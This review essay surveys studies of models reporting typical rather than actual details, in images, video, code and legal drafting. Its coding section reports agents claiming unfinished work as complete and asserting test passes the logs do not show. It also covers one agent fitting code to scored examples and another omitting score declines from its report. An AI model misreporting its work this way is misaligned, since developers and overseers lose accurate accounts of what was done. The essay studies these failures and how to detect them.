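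The models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. When the pictures showed animals with an extra leg, their average accuracy was 2.12%. Across all seven kinds of picture it was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers about altered pictures were the usual ones, such as four legs for a dog. Vo and colleagues report similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later. Asking the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little.

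The perfect score on unaltered pictures is a weaker control than it seems. It shows that the models recognised the animals and knew how many legs they usually have, but a model with that knowledge could get a perfect score without counting.

Removing the background is more informative. It cut the share of usual answers by about 41 percentage points, which suggests that the background had encouraged them. But accuracy rose by only 21 points, to 38.14%, so many of the usual answers were replaced by other wrong ones. Even with this weaker cue, the models often miscounted, which points to poor vision as well. Part of the gain in accuracy may also have come from the object being easier to see against a plain background.

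Vo and colleagues therefore tested whether image encoders preserve information about the extra leg. They trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, and it was 95.26% accurate on leg counting. This is the best evidence that the information was available and the language model failed to use it. The five commercial models don't give outsiders access to their encoders, so the classifier must have been trained on other models' encoders, and the result may not hold for Gemini or o3.

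The patterned grids show that expectations can come from the image itself as well as from general knowledge. Each grid had one cell that broke the pattern, and the models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time. Of their wrong answers, 56.02% matched the surrounding pattern, much as models in screenshot-to-code tests give an odd element the standard width. The other wrong answers didn't match the pattern, so poor vision better explains them.

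*Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) tested scenes rather than counts, using 400 artificial images of unlikely actions, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. Open models tended to describe something more common than what the image showed. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but introduced another error, in which a model rejected what the image showed as physically impossible. Better vision wouldn't fix this second error, because the model has already detected the unusual detail.

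### Missing steps and unusual events in video

Video is closer to the original idea of a script because it shows steps in order. One test in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) removes an action from a video and presents the rest as complete. A model that describes the missing action can't have misread it, because the video doesn't show it. The model makes the same error as Bower's readers, who recalled steps that the story had left out.

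The remaining frames can still imply a missing step. If a video shows a whole egg and then a fried one, somebody must have cracked it, and a report can reasonably include that. Saying that the cook cracked it on the edge of the pan adds a typical detail that the video doesn't support.

*MoHallBench* (2026) tests whether models report an action that often goes with an object when that action doesn't occur in the video. The model has to choose which action a person performs with the object, and the usual action is one of the wrong options. If the person only moves a cup, for instance, that option could be drinking. Another wrong option also involves the object but isn't chosen for being usual. If a model picks the usual action much more often than this other wrong option, its errors are not just random misreadings.

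Other tests use events that are themselves rare. EventHallusion has 397 videos, according to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026). Of these, 109 show only rare events, 193 mix common and rare events, and 95 come with misleading questions about events that don't occur. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026) describes NOAH, which inserts contradictory clips into about 9,000 videos to test whether a model ignores them and continues the surrounding story.

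A wrong answer about a rare event is harder to interpret than a report of a step that didn't happen. Rare events seldom appear in training data, so a model may fail to recognise one as well as having a prior against it. *No Place to Hide* (Huang et al., 2026) compares pairs of videos with nearly the same background but a different key event, which rules out scenery and camera movement as causes of a wrong answer, but not poor recognition of the event. *VideoHallu* (2025) separates questions that common sense can answer without the video from questions about impossible events, such as a watermelon that explodes and reassembles. A model that does well only on the first kind may not be using the video.

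Only some models tend to report the usual event instead of what a video shows. *When Perception Collides with Priors* (2026) places surreal events between realistic opening and closing segments, and finds that some models consistently answer from the video while others rely on common sense. The paper treats both extremes as failures, but answering from the video is right when the task is to report what it shows.

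### Images that nobody supplied

The simplest way to rule out poor vision as the cause of a false report is to leave out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images they never attached, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all among the leading models in late 2025. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind researchers use in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

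The wording of the question may be partly responsible. Asking what type of fracture is visible implies that there is an image and a fracture and, like a required field, leaves little room to answer "there is none." The result also doesn't show how often the prior overrides the image when the model is given one.

Not all the inventions are typical, either. Some models made up car number plates, which have no usual value. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model more often named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma.

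The usual answer depends on a model's training data and the prompt, so it can be an abnormal finding here even though the CT reports were always normal. CT generators learn from hospital reports, which consist mostly of normal findings. A general model has also learned from textbooks and websites, where a medical image more often illustrates a disease. That could explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test it.

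A model can also do well on a vision test without images. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 61.5% of the questions in MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test about microscope images, when it had the images and 44% when it did not. Random guessing among five options would give about 20%. When the prompt said that the images were missing and told the model to guess, its accuracy fell. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model uses hidden cues in the questions when it proceeds as if it had the images, so a test that tells a model to guess underestimates how much it can do without them.

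Training can teach models to decline questions that an image doesn't support, but it can also make them decline questions with a valid image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), open models received blank or wrong images and answered as if the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. After training, the rate for one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 9.4% across repeated training runs. The resulting models also declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions with a valid image, with the highest rates among those that invented the fewest answers.

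The error rate on blank images was only 0.4%. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image from the right field, such as one X-ray in place of another. A model can reject a blank image without examining details, but to reject the wrong X-ray it has to notice that what the question asks about isn't there, so poor vision is again a possible cause of the errors.

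## Code and coding agents' reports of their work

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the results. When it finishes a task, it usually writes a short report of what it changed and tested. The agent can write code that follows a familiar pattern when the specification asks for something else, and its report can list the usual steps (fixed, tested, working) whether or not they happened. The code should be based on the specification or design, and the report on the log of the agent's actions and their results. Either error can occur without the other, so an agent that writes good code may still claim a test run that never took place.

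### One card wider than the rest

Developers often give a model a screenshot of a web page and ask for code that reproduces it. *Pattern over Pixels* tests whether models preserve a single odd element in a repeated pattern. The researchers chose 30 web pages with a stack of cards (boxes of content) and a series of similar text items, such as a menu. They changed the width of one card, or the font size of one text item, to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of the normal value. Each model received a screenshot of the altered page and the page's code, with the altered value left blank for the model to fill in. The neighbouring elements were set to 100%, so a model that answered 100% was continuing the pattern.

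| Model | Card width: correct | Card width: answered 100% | Font size: correct | Font size: answered 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 68.61% | 26.39% | 13.89% | 70.56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.44% | 81.94% | 0.83% | 96.11% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 8.33% | 69.44% | 10.28% | 66.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.06% | 83.33% | 8.89% | 79.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.39% | 87.78% | 5.56% | 88.06% |
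| Mean | 21.17% | 69.78% | 7.89% | 80.22% |

In one case, a card on a forum page had a width of 120%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 observed that the card extended beyond its container and estimated the width at about 118%. The answer had to be a multiple of ten, so the model rounded this to 120%. It then wrote that "100% seems most consistent with the pattern" and answered 100%.

This case is not typical. The researchers had a language model sort the 237 written explanations that came with wrong answers of 100%. Of these, 59.1% described the altered element as matching its neighbours, 26.2% mentioned only the code, and 14.8% noted the difference and then overrode it. The share of overrides was much higher for Opus, at 10 of 22. The published rates imply that the three models that showed their reasoning answered 100% about 3,800 times, so only about 6% of those answers came with an explanation.

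The models continued the pattern more often when the difference was harder to see. For cards, the share of 100% answers was 50.7% when the altered card was at 80%, and 82.2% when it was at 110%. The share was also lower for a card in the middle of the stack (61.67%) than for one at either end (73.83%). Covering parts of the screenshot with random rectangles raised the share by about four percentage points.

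The odds formula predicts this, because the decision depends more on the prior when the image provides weak evidence. But a model that couldn't see the difference at all would also do best to answer 100%, since matching cards are normal and the task didn't allow "can't tell". The researchers conclude that the pattern often suppresses the perception of the difference, though their data can't distinguish this from the model failing to see the difference and making a sensible guess. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the model to recreate a named pattern, such as four stacked cards.

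GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.3-Codex, the only two models that reported their reasoning tokens, gave fewer pattern answers when they reasoned longer. GPT-5.3 Instant used no reasoning tokens in 806 of its 1,440 trials, and it gave the pattern answer, "100%", in 93.2% of those. With around 64 reasoning tokens, that rate was 40.8%, and further reasoning hardly changed it. Its accuracy reached only 21.3%, so many of its other answers were also wrong. For GPT-5.3-Codex, pattern answers fell from 78.1% at the lowest effort level to about 40%. Because each model set its own reasoning length, longer reasoning may have helped it detect the odd element, or detecting the element may have led to longer reasoning.

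### Familiar programs and changed requirements

The pattern in these web pages is in the file the model is given, but a habit from training can also override the code a model receives. *LiveFMBench* (2026) tests whether models can write formal specifications, which are statements about a program that software can check. In one example, a model that was supposed to annotate a C program also rewrote one of its global variables as a macro, another common way to define a constant in C. The paper attributes this to coding habits from training. The change did no harm in that file, but the paper warns that such changes can create security risks elsewhere.

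The model also weakened an assertion (a condition that must hold when the program runs) in the same program, and the paper attributes that to an attempt to pass the evaluation. The two changes look alike to someone comparing the output with the original, and the paper tests neither explanation.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 sets of programming tasks. They altered each task in small steps and measured the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. On a 0-to-1 scale, StarCoder's drops reached 0.8 on one set, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most sets. A large drop suggests that a model had memorised the original task, although Djiré and colleagues point out that it may instead know too little to solve the altered one.

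The study's alterations were so small that a person would give the same answer to both versions, so it can't show whether a model writes the well-known program when the requirement really changes. A researcher could test this by reversing one rule of a well-known exercise and counting how many of the wrong programs are correct for the original rule. The second-letter acronym task, which o1 did easily, is closer to this design.

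Coding agents can also write code that fits a task's examples instead of its requirements. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents from written requirements. In ten of the tasks, the coding agents started from scratch and had two example cases to practise on. The researchers then tested each finished agent on six hidden cases, which also covered requirements missing from the examples. Eleven finished agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them, built by Qwen3.6, recognised phrases from the two examples and ran database queries written for those examples, and it failed all six hidden cases.

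This is a poor example of script completion. The agent received scores on the two examples after each attempt, so it most likely fitted the program to the cases that earned points. Nothing suggests that queries about those two databases were typical in its training data.

### What false work reports claim

In the largest study of agents' reports, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. They started with cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They were able to check 339 of these claims against the record of the work, and sorted them into eleven subtypes.

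| Group | Claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Unfinished work reported as complete (110); behaviour that fails under a promised condition (71); an intermediate result treated as proof that something works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Results of checks (21); actions (13); quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unproven causes (25); incorrect rules (17) |
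| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source of information (3) |

Some claims belong to more than one group. Only 13 misstate whether or when an action took place, or what it changed, so agents rarely invented a step outright. Most of the false reports describe real work but overstate it.

In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to an online repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's request was still open. In another, the agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

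A repair usually ends with working code, so a report that adds "working" without evidence fits the definition of script-completion confabulation. But an agent can also write "all changes are in place" because it overlooked part of the job. The 69.3% figure includes both kinds of error, so it does not measure how often script completion occurs.

The selection of cases probably leaves out some invented steps. Users who get an error message have a reason to challenge the agent's report, but when the program works they have little reason to ask whether the agent really ran the tests, so an invented test run may go unnoticed. A case also counted only if the agent admitted the problem.

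To find out how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of sessions and checked one report from each, whether or not anyone had complained. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not establish, and 57 contained three or more. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because there was no test. The sessions came from early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in companies' private projects.

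After a challenge, users sent an average of 4.29 messages (median three) before the problem was settled. The agents' responses and commands took an average of 12.71 minutes (median 5.57), and more than 32 minutes in one case in ten. These times exclude the gaps before the user's next message, so they don't measure the user's own work. They include time spent finishing or repairing the code, and some of that work would have been necessary even after an accurate report.

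Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The false reports may have contributed to this difference, but users may also have been unhappy because their software didn't work.

A false claim can also become a source for later work. One agent created four files for pending tasks, which brought the total from six to ten, but it reported 14. The wrong number was also in a status file, which the agent corrected after the user asked about it. If the user hadn't asked, another agent could have read the file and correctly copied the wrong total into its own report.

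### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the record. It receives the report and everything that came before it, but not the user's later reaction. It picks out the claims it can check, looks for relevant evidence, and marks each claim as faithful or unfaithful, with a reason and an excerpt. The four groups of errors guide the search. For a claim of success, for instance, the program checks which parts of the task the evidence covers.

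For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines the first two rows into one score, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The test used 2,356 claims, all of which the researchers had been able to settle, so performance on claims they could not settle is unknown. The published scores imply that about 480 of the tested claims, or one in five, were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of these while the simple question missed about 195.

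Whether one of the false alarms was really false depends on what counts as support. A report said that the command "npm install" had generated package-lock.json. The log showed that the file was absent before the command and that the command succeeded, but nobody checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while FaithDetector flagged it. On the strict reading of "follows from", FaithDetector was right, because a normal side effect is the kind of detail a script supplies. But a detector that flags every normal side effect could produce too many alarms to be useful to a developer.

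### Why the rates differ

Wang and colleagues found fewer false reports. They compared agents' final reports with the record of the work on tasks that involved either building an agent from nothing or improving an existing one. The record contradicted 9 of 61 reports, or about 15%. In four of the nine, the agent said the code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. In another, Qwen3.6 called its research tool complete and validated one round after both example cases had scored 5 out of 100.

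All nine reports that the record contradicted were among the 40 that claimed completion, rather than the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the nine had been spread at random over the 61 reports, the chance of this split would be less than 2%. But the split is partly due to the audit's design, because the audit was designed to find false claims of completion, and reports that admit failure contain fewer of them.

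The studies' different definitions also explain much of the gap between 15% and 37%. Wang and colleagues counted a report only if the record contradicted it. Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, and they included wrong explanations as well as claims about the work. Wang and colleagues did not treat a report as false because the product failed the hidden cases, since the agent had never received them. Products built from scratch averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on those cases, so a looser definition could have produced a much higher rate.

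The lowest figures come from *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on software repairs they could not finish because something in the environment blocked them, such as a file they had no permission to edit. To end a task, the agent filled in a short form with a yes-or-no field for whether tests had passed. In one experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, 13 of 510 blocked runs (2.5%) contained an unsupported claim that tests had passed. The count rose to 22 (4.3%) when it included work that continued after a request for help led to the obstacle being removed.

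These percentages are shares of all runs, including those without such a claim. Most agents that can't edit a file have little reason to report that they tested the repair successfully, and the form gave them an easy way to say so. In the main experiment, the same model marked the work as unverified at the end of 96.5% of its runs with lasting obstacles. When nothing blocked the repair, it made unsupported claims in 14 of 149 runs (9.4%), almost four times the rate in blocked runs.

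| Study | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any claim that the record contradicts or does not establish | 162 of 435 (37%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Individual claims of that kind, among those settled | About 480 of 2,356 (20%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports that the record contradicts | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, among reports asserting completion | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
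| Chen and colleagues | Unblocked runs with an unsupported claim that tests passed | 14 of 149 (9.4%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Blocked runs with such a claim | 13 of 510 (2.5%) |

The 2.5% figure is also weak evidence about other models. Across all eight models in the main experiment, agents claimed 5,674 times that tests had passed. The researchers confirmed 37 of these claims, refuted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved. The share of false claims could therefore be from 0.30% to 99.35%.

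### Four explanations for a false "tests pass"

If an agent's report ends with "all tests pass" but the log contains no successful test run, the agent may have learned that such reports end that way. People who describe a change to a program often mention that the tests pass, and most of them have presumably run the tests. A model that learns from their descriptions can pick up the sentence without learning when it is true, as it can with "lungs clear". Yang and colleagues quote reports that end similarly, with "Done", "All clean" or "All tasks complete". But they selected those examples because they were false, and accurate reports may end with the same words.

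Training may also have rewarded the claim. If a judge scores an agent's work partly by reading its report, a confident ending can raise the score above what the work deserves. Yang and colleagues cite the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what software tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. So training can produce false assurances, though this model was simulating tools, not reporting its own work. Some judges are harder to influence. In another experiment they cite, a fixed persuasive answer that ignored the task won less than 1% of its comparisons.

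Sometimes the agent misreads a result. In one session, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". That left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Biome can print that line, which looks like good news, even when it has found problems. Misreported check results make up only 21 of the 339 disputed claims, so misreading can't be the main explanation for the collection. Misjudging what a genuine result proves, as with the plugin, is much more common.

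The last possibility is deception. To deceive, the model must have the information that its claim is false and make the claim to mislead the reader. The agents' later admissions are weak evidence of deception, because they often came after the agent had rechecked its work or the user had supplied new evidence.

A report by DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *AgentSWE* looks more suspicious. The agent had noted that four tasks got worse in the version it delivered, but it left these declines out of its report. It also wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although one of them was among the four and had fallen from 36 to 22. The false zero understates that task's score but also hides its decline, so the report could be either a careless summary or an attempt to impress. Llama 3's "infield" error shows that a model can have the right answer in its context and write something else without any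 plausible motive to deceive.

These explanations can be true together. Rewards for confident reports could strengthen a format that the model had already learned from people. None of these studies separates the causes, but an experiment could stop a single coding session just before the report. The researcher would then prepare four versions of the log, in which the tests pass, fail, give an ambiguous result or never run, and have the model write many reports from each.

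| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Learned format | The model claims a pass even when no test ran, also does so in a typical report written without a log, and does so less often when the layout has no place for test results |
| Reward for apparent success | False claims increase during training with a judge that reads only the report, but not with one that also checks the log |
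| Misread result | Errors are concentrated in the ambiguous version, and some passes become failures |
| Deception | The model can state the true result when asked, and claims a pass more often when the reader has no access to the log |

A correct answer to a direct question would not establish deception, because a model that fills in a learned format could also retrieve the true result when asked. It is more informative to test whether false reports become rarer when the model is told that somebody will check the log, but that warning could simply make the model more careful. Researchers should therefore also count errors that do not flatter the agent, such as a wrong number of files. If those fall just as much, greater care is the better explanation.

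## Legal drafting and summaries of cases

Few studies have directly measured script-completion confabulation in legal work. Most research on legal hallucination counts invented or misused authorities, such as a case that doesn't exist or a real statute cited for something it doesn't provide. It rarely counts standard terms that a model adds to a contract even though they contradict the facts of the deal. Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ACORD* that they knew of no contract benchmark focused on drafting.

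*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of legal authorities, covered 15,000 US federal cases and found hallucination rates of 58% to 88%, according to *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark for legal models. The rates varied with the level of the court and the prominence of the case. That variation doesn't show whether the wrong answers were typical ones. If a model named a famous judge whenever it couldn't identify who wrote an opinion, the error would resemble the "Dubai" answers in the overshadowing experiments. But a model could also do worse on some courts because it has less information about them. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to check whether the wrong answers name famous judges more often than their share of opinions would predict.

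### A draft with two changes

Suppose a coffee roaster agrees to supply a hotel chain for two years. Their one-page term sheet gives either side 60 days to fix a breach before the other can end the contract, and it doesn't mention exclusivity. The roaster's lawyer has a language model turn the term sheet into a full contract, and the draft changes the deal in two ways.

| | Term sheet | Draft | Form of the error |
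|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cure a breach | 60 days | 30 days | Replaces an agreed term |
| Exclusivity | Nothing | The roaster may not supply other hotels in the region | Fills a gap |

If the roasting machine fails six months in and takes 45 days to repair, the roaster would be back in business with 15 days to spare under the agreed term, but the draft would let the hotel chain leave after 30 days. If the chain pays $20,000 a month, the roaster could lose $360,000 in sales over the remaining 18 months. The exclusivity clause costs money even if nothing goes wrong. A roaster that sells $8,000 of coffee a month to other hotels would have to give up $192,000 in sales over the two years or be in breach from the first day.

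A lawyer who compares the draft with the term sheet can easily find the shorter cure period, but neither change looks odd in the draft alone. Wang and colleagues reproduce five real clauses that let a party end a contract without giving a reason, with notice periods ranging from two weeks to 120 days. Notice periods are not cure periods, but this range shows how little a reader can tell from the number alone. The draft may also contain the usual clause stating that it replaces all earlier agreements, which could make it hard for the roaster to rely on the term sheet after signing.

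A draft is a proposal, and a twenty-page contract has to contain terms that a one-page term sheet lacks, so the exclusivity clause can be acceptable even though the term sheet doesn't support it. It becomes script-completion confabulation when the draft presents it as something the parties agreed to. The 30-day period can't be defended as a proposal, because the parties had already settled that point.

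### What studies of drafting have found

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small models write 22 types of contract clause, including confidentiality, indemnity and termination. The clauses were for business deals with other businesses, consumers and governments, and each prompt targeted one of 34 failure modes. A panel of three language models scored roughly 8,900 clauses on nine qualities, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to be void, illegal or the subject of a lawsuit), and people reviewed about a tenth of them. A clause's final score was its worst score on any quality, so polished wording could not make up for a serious legal defect. About 24% of the clauses were ready to use, and 23% scored 4 or 5.

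The 34 failure modes fall into eight families, and only parts of these fit the definition of script-completion confabulation. Contextual mismatch fits when a clause suits the usual deal but not the parties or transaction in the prompt. An assumed jurisdiction fits when the model names the law or courts that such contracts usually name, although nothing in the prompt supports it. In consumer contracts, Narayanan and Singh found assumptions about jurisdiction that could conflict with consumer protection rules.

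The study gives no separate rate for either error. Prompts about jurisdiction had an average risk score of 3.23, one of the worst, but a clause could get a high score for any serious defect. The jurisdiction clauses were weak mainly because they left out necessary details. One example, "This Agreement shall be governed by applicable law," doesn't name a jurisdiction, so it doesn't assume one.

Most of the other failures were also omissions or vague wording. Termination clauses often had no cure period, which is almost the reverse of the roaster's problem, since the model left out a standard protection. Fit with the scenario was among the models' strongest qualities. However, the prompts gave a context and a legal constraint, not a full list of negotiated terms, so the models had few chances to overwrite one. More capable models might also do better than these four, which are all cheap, lightweight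 versions.

Wang and colleagues report the opposite complaint, that a model's language wasn't typical enough. Lawyers in their study edited a clause the model had written to limit a seller's liability. They objected to its last section because it was "not commonly seen in commercial contracts" and had no clear purpose.

Another of the lawyers' edits fixed an error that does resemble script completion. The model had opened the clause with "Notwithstanding any provision to the contrary", a stock legal phrase that makes a term override the rest of the contract. The phrase would also have overridden the exceptions to the limit listed in the next section, such as fraud, so the lawyers replaced it with a reference to those exceptions. This single sample clause shows that both problems can occur, but not which is more common.

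Das, Le and colleagues (2025), in *LawFlow*, found that models reviewing contracts apply general standards without enough regard for what the client wants. Law students wrote agreements for small businesses in simulated consultations, and a model then assessed their work. The model warned that a rule requiring unanimous decisions could cause deadlock. The student had chosen the rule deliberately, to make the members of a very small company compromise, and a law professor agreed that deadlock was much less of a problem with two members.

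A comment like this does no harm if the lawyer can reject it. If the same model had rewritten the agreement without comment, it might have replaced the unanimity rule with majority voting, just as the roaster's draft replaced 60 days with 30. Das and colleagues did not test this. The professor also agreed with some of the model's criticisms, including that the agreement lacked a method for valuing a member's share. The professor compared a model's draft with a student's in two cases, and the model's was better in one, partly because it provided for children the students had overlooked.

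The same study compared how students and models worked through a consultation. OpenAI's o1 covered 85% of the optional steps on tax and the students covered 39%, although most of the scenarios involved little tax. o1 seems to have followed a script regardless of the client, but DeepSeek-R1 covered only 19% of these steps, so the two models did not share the habit. Covering an unnecessary step is also different from making a false statement. Das and colleagues add that their prompts may partly explain the fixed order in which the models worked.

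### When the law supplies the missing term

The best argument for letting a model fill gaps in a contract is that the law already does. If a contract for the sale of goods doesn't state a price or a delivery time, American law can supply a reasonable one. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer had given Wood the exclusive right to market her designs, but he hadn't expressly promised anything in return. Judge Benjamin Cardozo inferred a promise to make reasonable efforts, partly from the exclusivity and the agreement to share profits. A model that adds a sensible term to a draft might seem to do the same job earlier and more cheaply.

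However, a legal default differs from a customary clause. A legal default applies when the contract doesn't address the issue, whereas exclusivity normally applies only if the supplier promises it. Without that promise, the supplier is free to sell to anyone. By adding the customary clause, the model takes away a freedom that the roaster would have had if the draft hadn't mentioned exclusivity.

The reason for the silence also matters. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) describes three possible reasons, which can overlap: the parties disagreed and decided not to settle the point, they shared an understanding that wasn't worth writing down, or they never thought of it. If the hotel chain asked for exclusivity and the roaster refused, both may have left it out of the term sheet to get the deal signed. A draft that includes exclusivity would then give the chain something it had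 failed to win. A model that has only the term sheet can't tell which of these happened, but the lawyer can ask the client.

Arbel and Hoffman also tested how well readers can guess a missing term. They took three real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed, and asked how a dispute under that clause should end, with four answers to choose from. Members of the public were right 55% of the time, lawyers and judges 59%, and six language models 88%. Without the contract, the models still scored 68%, so much of their success came from general expectations.

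In a larger test with 119 recent contracts, the models were right 87% of the time on average. A language model sorted the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual legal or market default. The six models were right 93.6% of the time when a clause followed the default, but only 59.8% of the time when a clause reversed it.

These figures imply that about 97 of the 119 clauses followed the default. A program that always chose the usual term would score about 82%, only five points below the models, but would get every unusual clause wrong. The 22 or so unusual clauses account for 53 of the models' roughly 90 errors. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and in each the hidden clause reversed a default. One of these clauses let a license holder transfer its rights to anyone without the owner's consent.

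Still, a model that recited the default would score almost zero on these clauses, and the models scored 59.8%, so they did use the rest of the contract. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a contract contains more evidence of its missing terms than scholars have assumed. That supports using a model to suggest a term, but not to add one without telling anyone, because the models are least reliable on unusual deals, where the client has most to lose.

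Experience can have the same drawback in people. One of the three contracts was between a drinks company and its bottle supplier. The drinks company had forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. Lawyers often answered that the company owed nothing without a signed purchase order, which is a common arrangement. But the hidden clause also required it to pay for bottles produced based on a forecast. The public and the law students did better than the lawyers on this question.

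The models that got this question right all failed the next one, about the price the supplier could charge. In 81 of 84 runs they chose the price listed at the start of the contract, though the hidden clause set a different one. As in the screenshot-to-code tests, the wrong value came from elsewhere in the same document.

All these tests hid the correct term, so a wrong answer could still be a reasonable guess. The tests are relevant to the exclusivity clause, which the term sheet doesn't mention. They don't show how often a model would change 60 days to 30 when the agreed figure is in its input.

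Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can contest. The party offering it would disclose the model, version and prompt. The other party could run its own query, and a judge would decide and give reasons. They also suggest that parties could name a model in the contract.

By the same principle, a draft can include a default if it labels it as one and the client can refuse it before signing. For example, the model could put the exclusivity clause in brackets with the note "This clause is not in the term sheet. It is common in supply contracts but would bar sales to other hotels. Should we include it?" A label would not justify the 30-day period. The clause has to give 60 days, though the model could remark that 30 is more common, if that is true.

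### Invented outcomes in case summaries

A summary of a judgment should not contain defaults, even labeled ones. Whether the court upheld the decision below is a matter of fact, and a summary that gives the usual outcome instead of the real one is wrong.

*TriBench-Ko* includes an example of such an error. Korea's Supreme Court had found a mortgage void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. The court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. According to a false summary, the Supreme Court upheld that reasoning. The summary also described the plaintiff's court filing as procedurally invalid, which the judgment did not support. If most appeals fail, "upheld" is the typical outcome, and the summary would count as script-completion confabulation.

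But the benchmark's creators supplied the false summary, and the 13 models only judged whether summaries like it were accurate. The model that accepted this one, A.X-3.1-Light, answered yes to every question in the benchmark, so its answer is not evidence that it prefers the usual outcome.

Invented content in summaries was one of the easiest problems for the models to detect. They judged those items correctly 86% of the time on average, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 58%. For summaries with missing content, they scored 60%, barely better than the 58% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer. A model that checks case summaries may therefore catch an invented ruling but miss that the summary leaves out why the court disagreed with the lower court. The benchmark doesn't measure how often models invent rulings when they write summaries themselves.

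*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models' own answers to 3,414 questions on Chinese law. It sorts errors into 27 types, five of which concern procedure: the wrong court, deadline, step, outcome or route of appeal. Most of its examples misstate the law rather than what happened in a case. In one, the answer gives a defendant 30 days to respond when the law allows 15, an error a model might make because 30 days is a common deadline.

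A type called fact fabrication fits the definition better. In the example, the model states that a couple divorced by agreement, which the question doesn't mention. If couples in similar cases usually divorce that way, the model has added a typical step. The researchers did not record whether the invented facts were typical, so readers can't tell from the number of fabrications how many came from a script.

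Answers with a wrong procedural step were about 2.6 times as likely as the average answer to contain a wrong procedural outcome. A model that followed the script for the wrong kind of proceeding could produce this pattern, because each later step would also be wrong. But both errors can occur only when a question involves procedure, and that alone would make them appear together. Comparing only answers to questions about procedure would remove this problem.

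Even the best system made at least one of the 27 types of error in 89% of its attempts. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary legal work because, of the closed questions, the researchers kept only those that six other models failed on all four tries. The results for correct answers are more relevant to summaries. On average, 68% of the correct answers to closed questions still contained a legal error in the reasoning. A lawyer who checks only that a summary gives the right outcome could miss an invented step leading to it.

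## Checking each statement against the source

The most direct way to find unsupported statements is to look for each statement's support in the source. A lawyer who compares the roaster's contract with the term sheet clause by clause does this informally. A person or a program can do it systematically in four steps.

1. Split the output into single claims. "Lisinopril stopped, losartan started" contains two, and either could be wrong without the other.
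2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. Label each claim supported, contradicted or not found.
4. If the claim describes a step, record how far that step got in the source (offered, planned, done or withdrawn) and compare this with the output.

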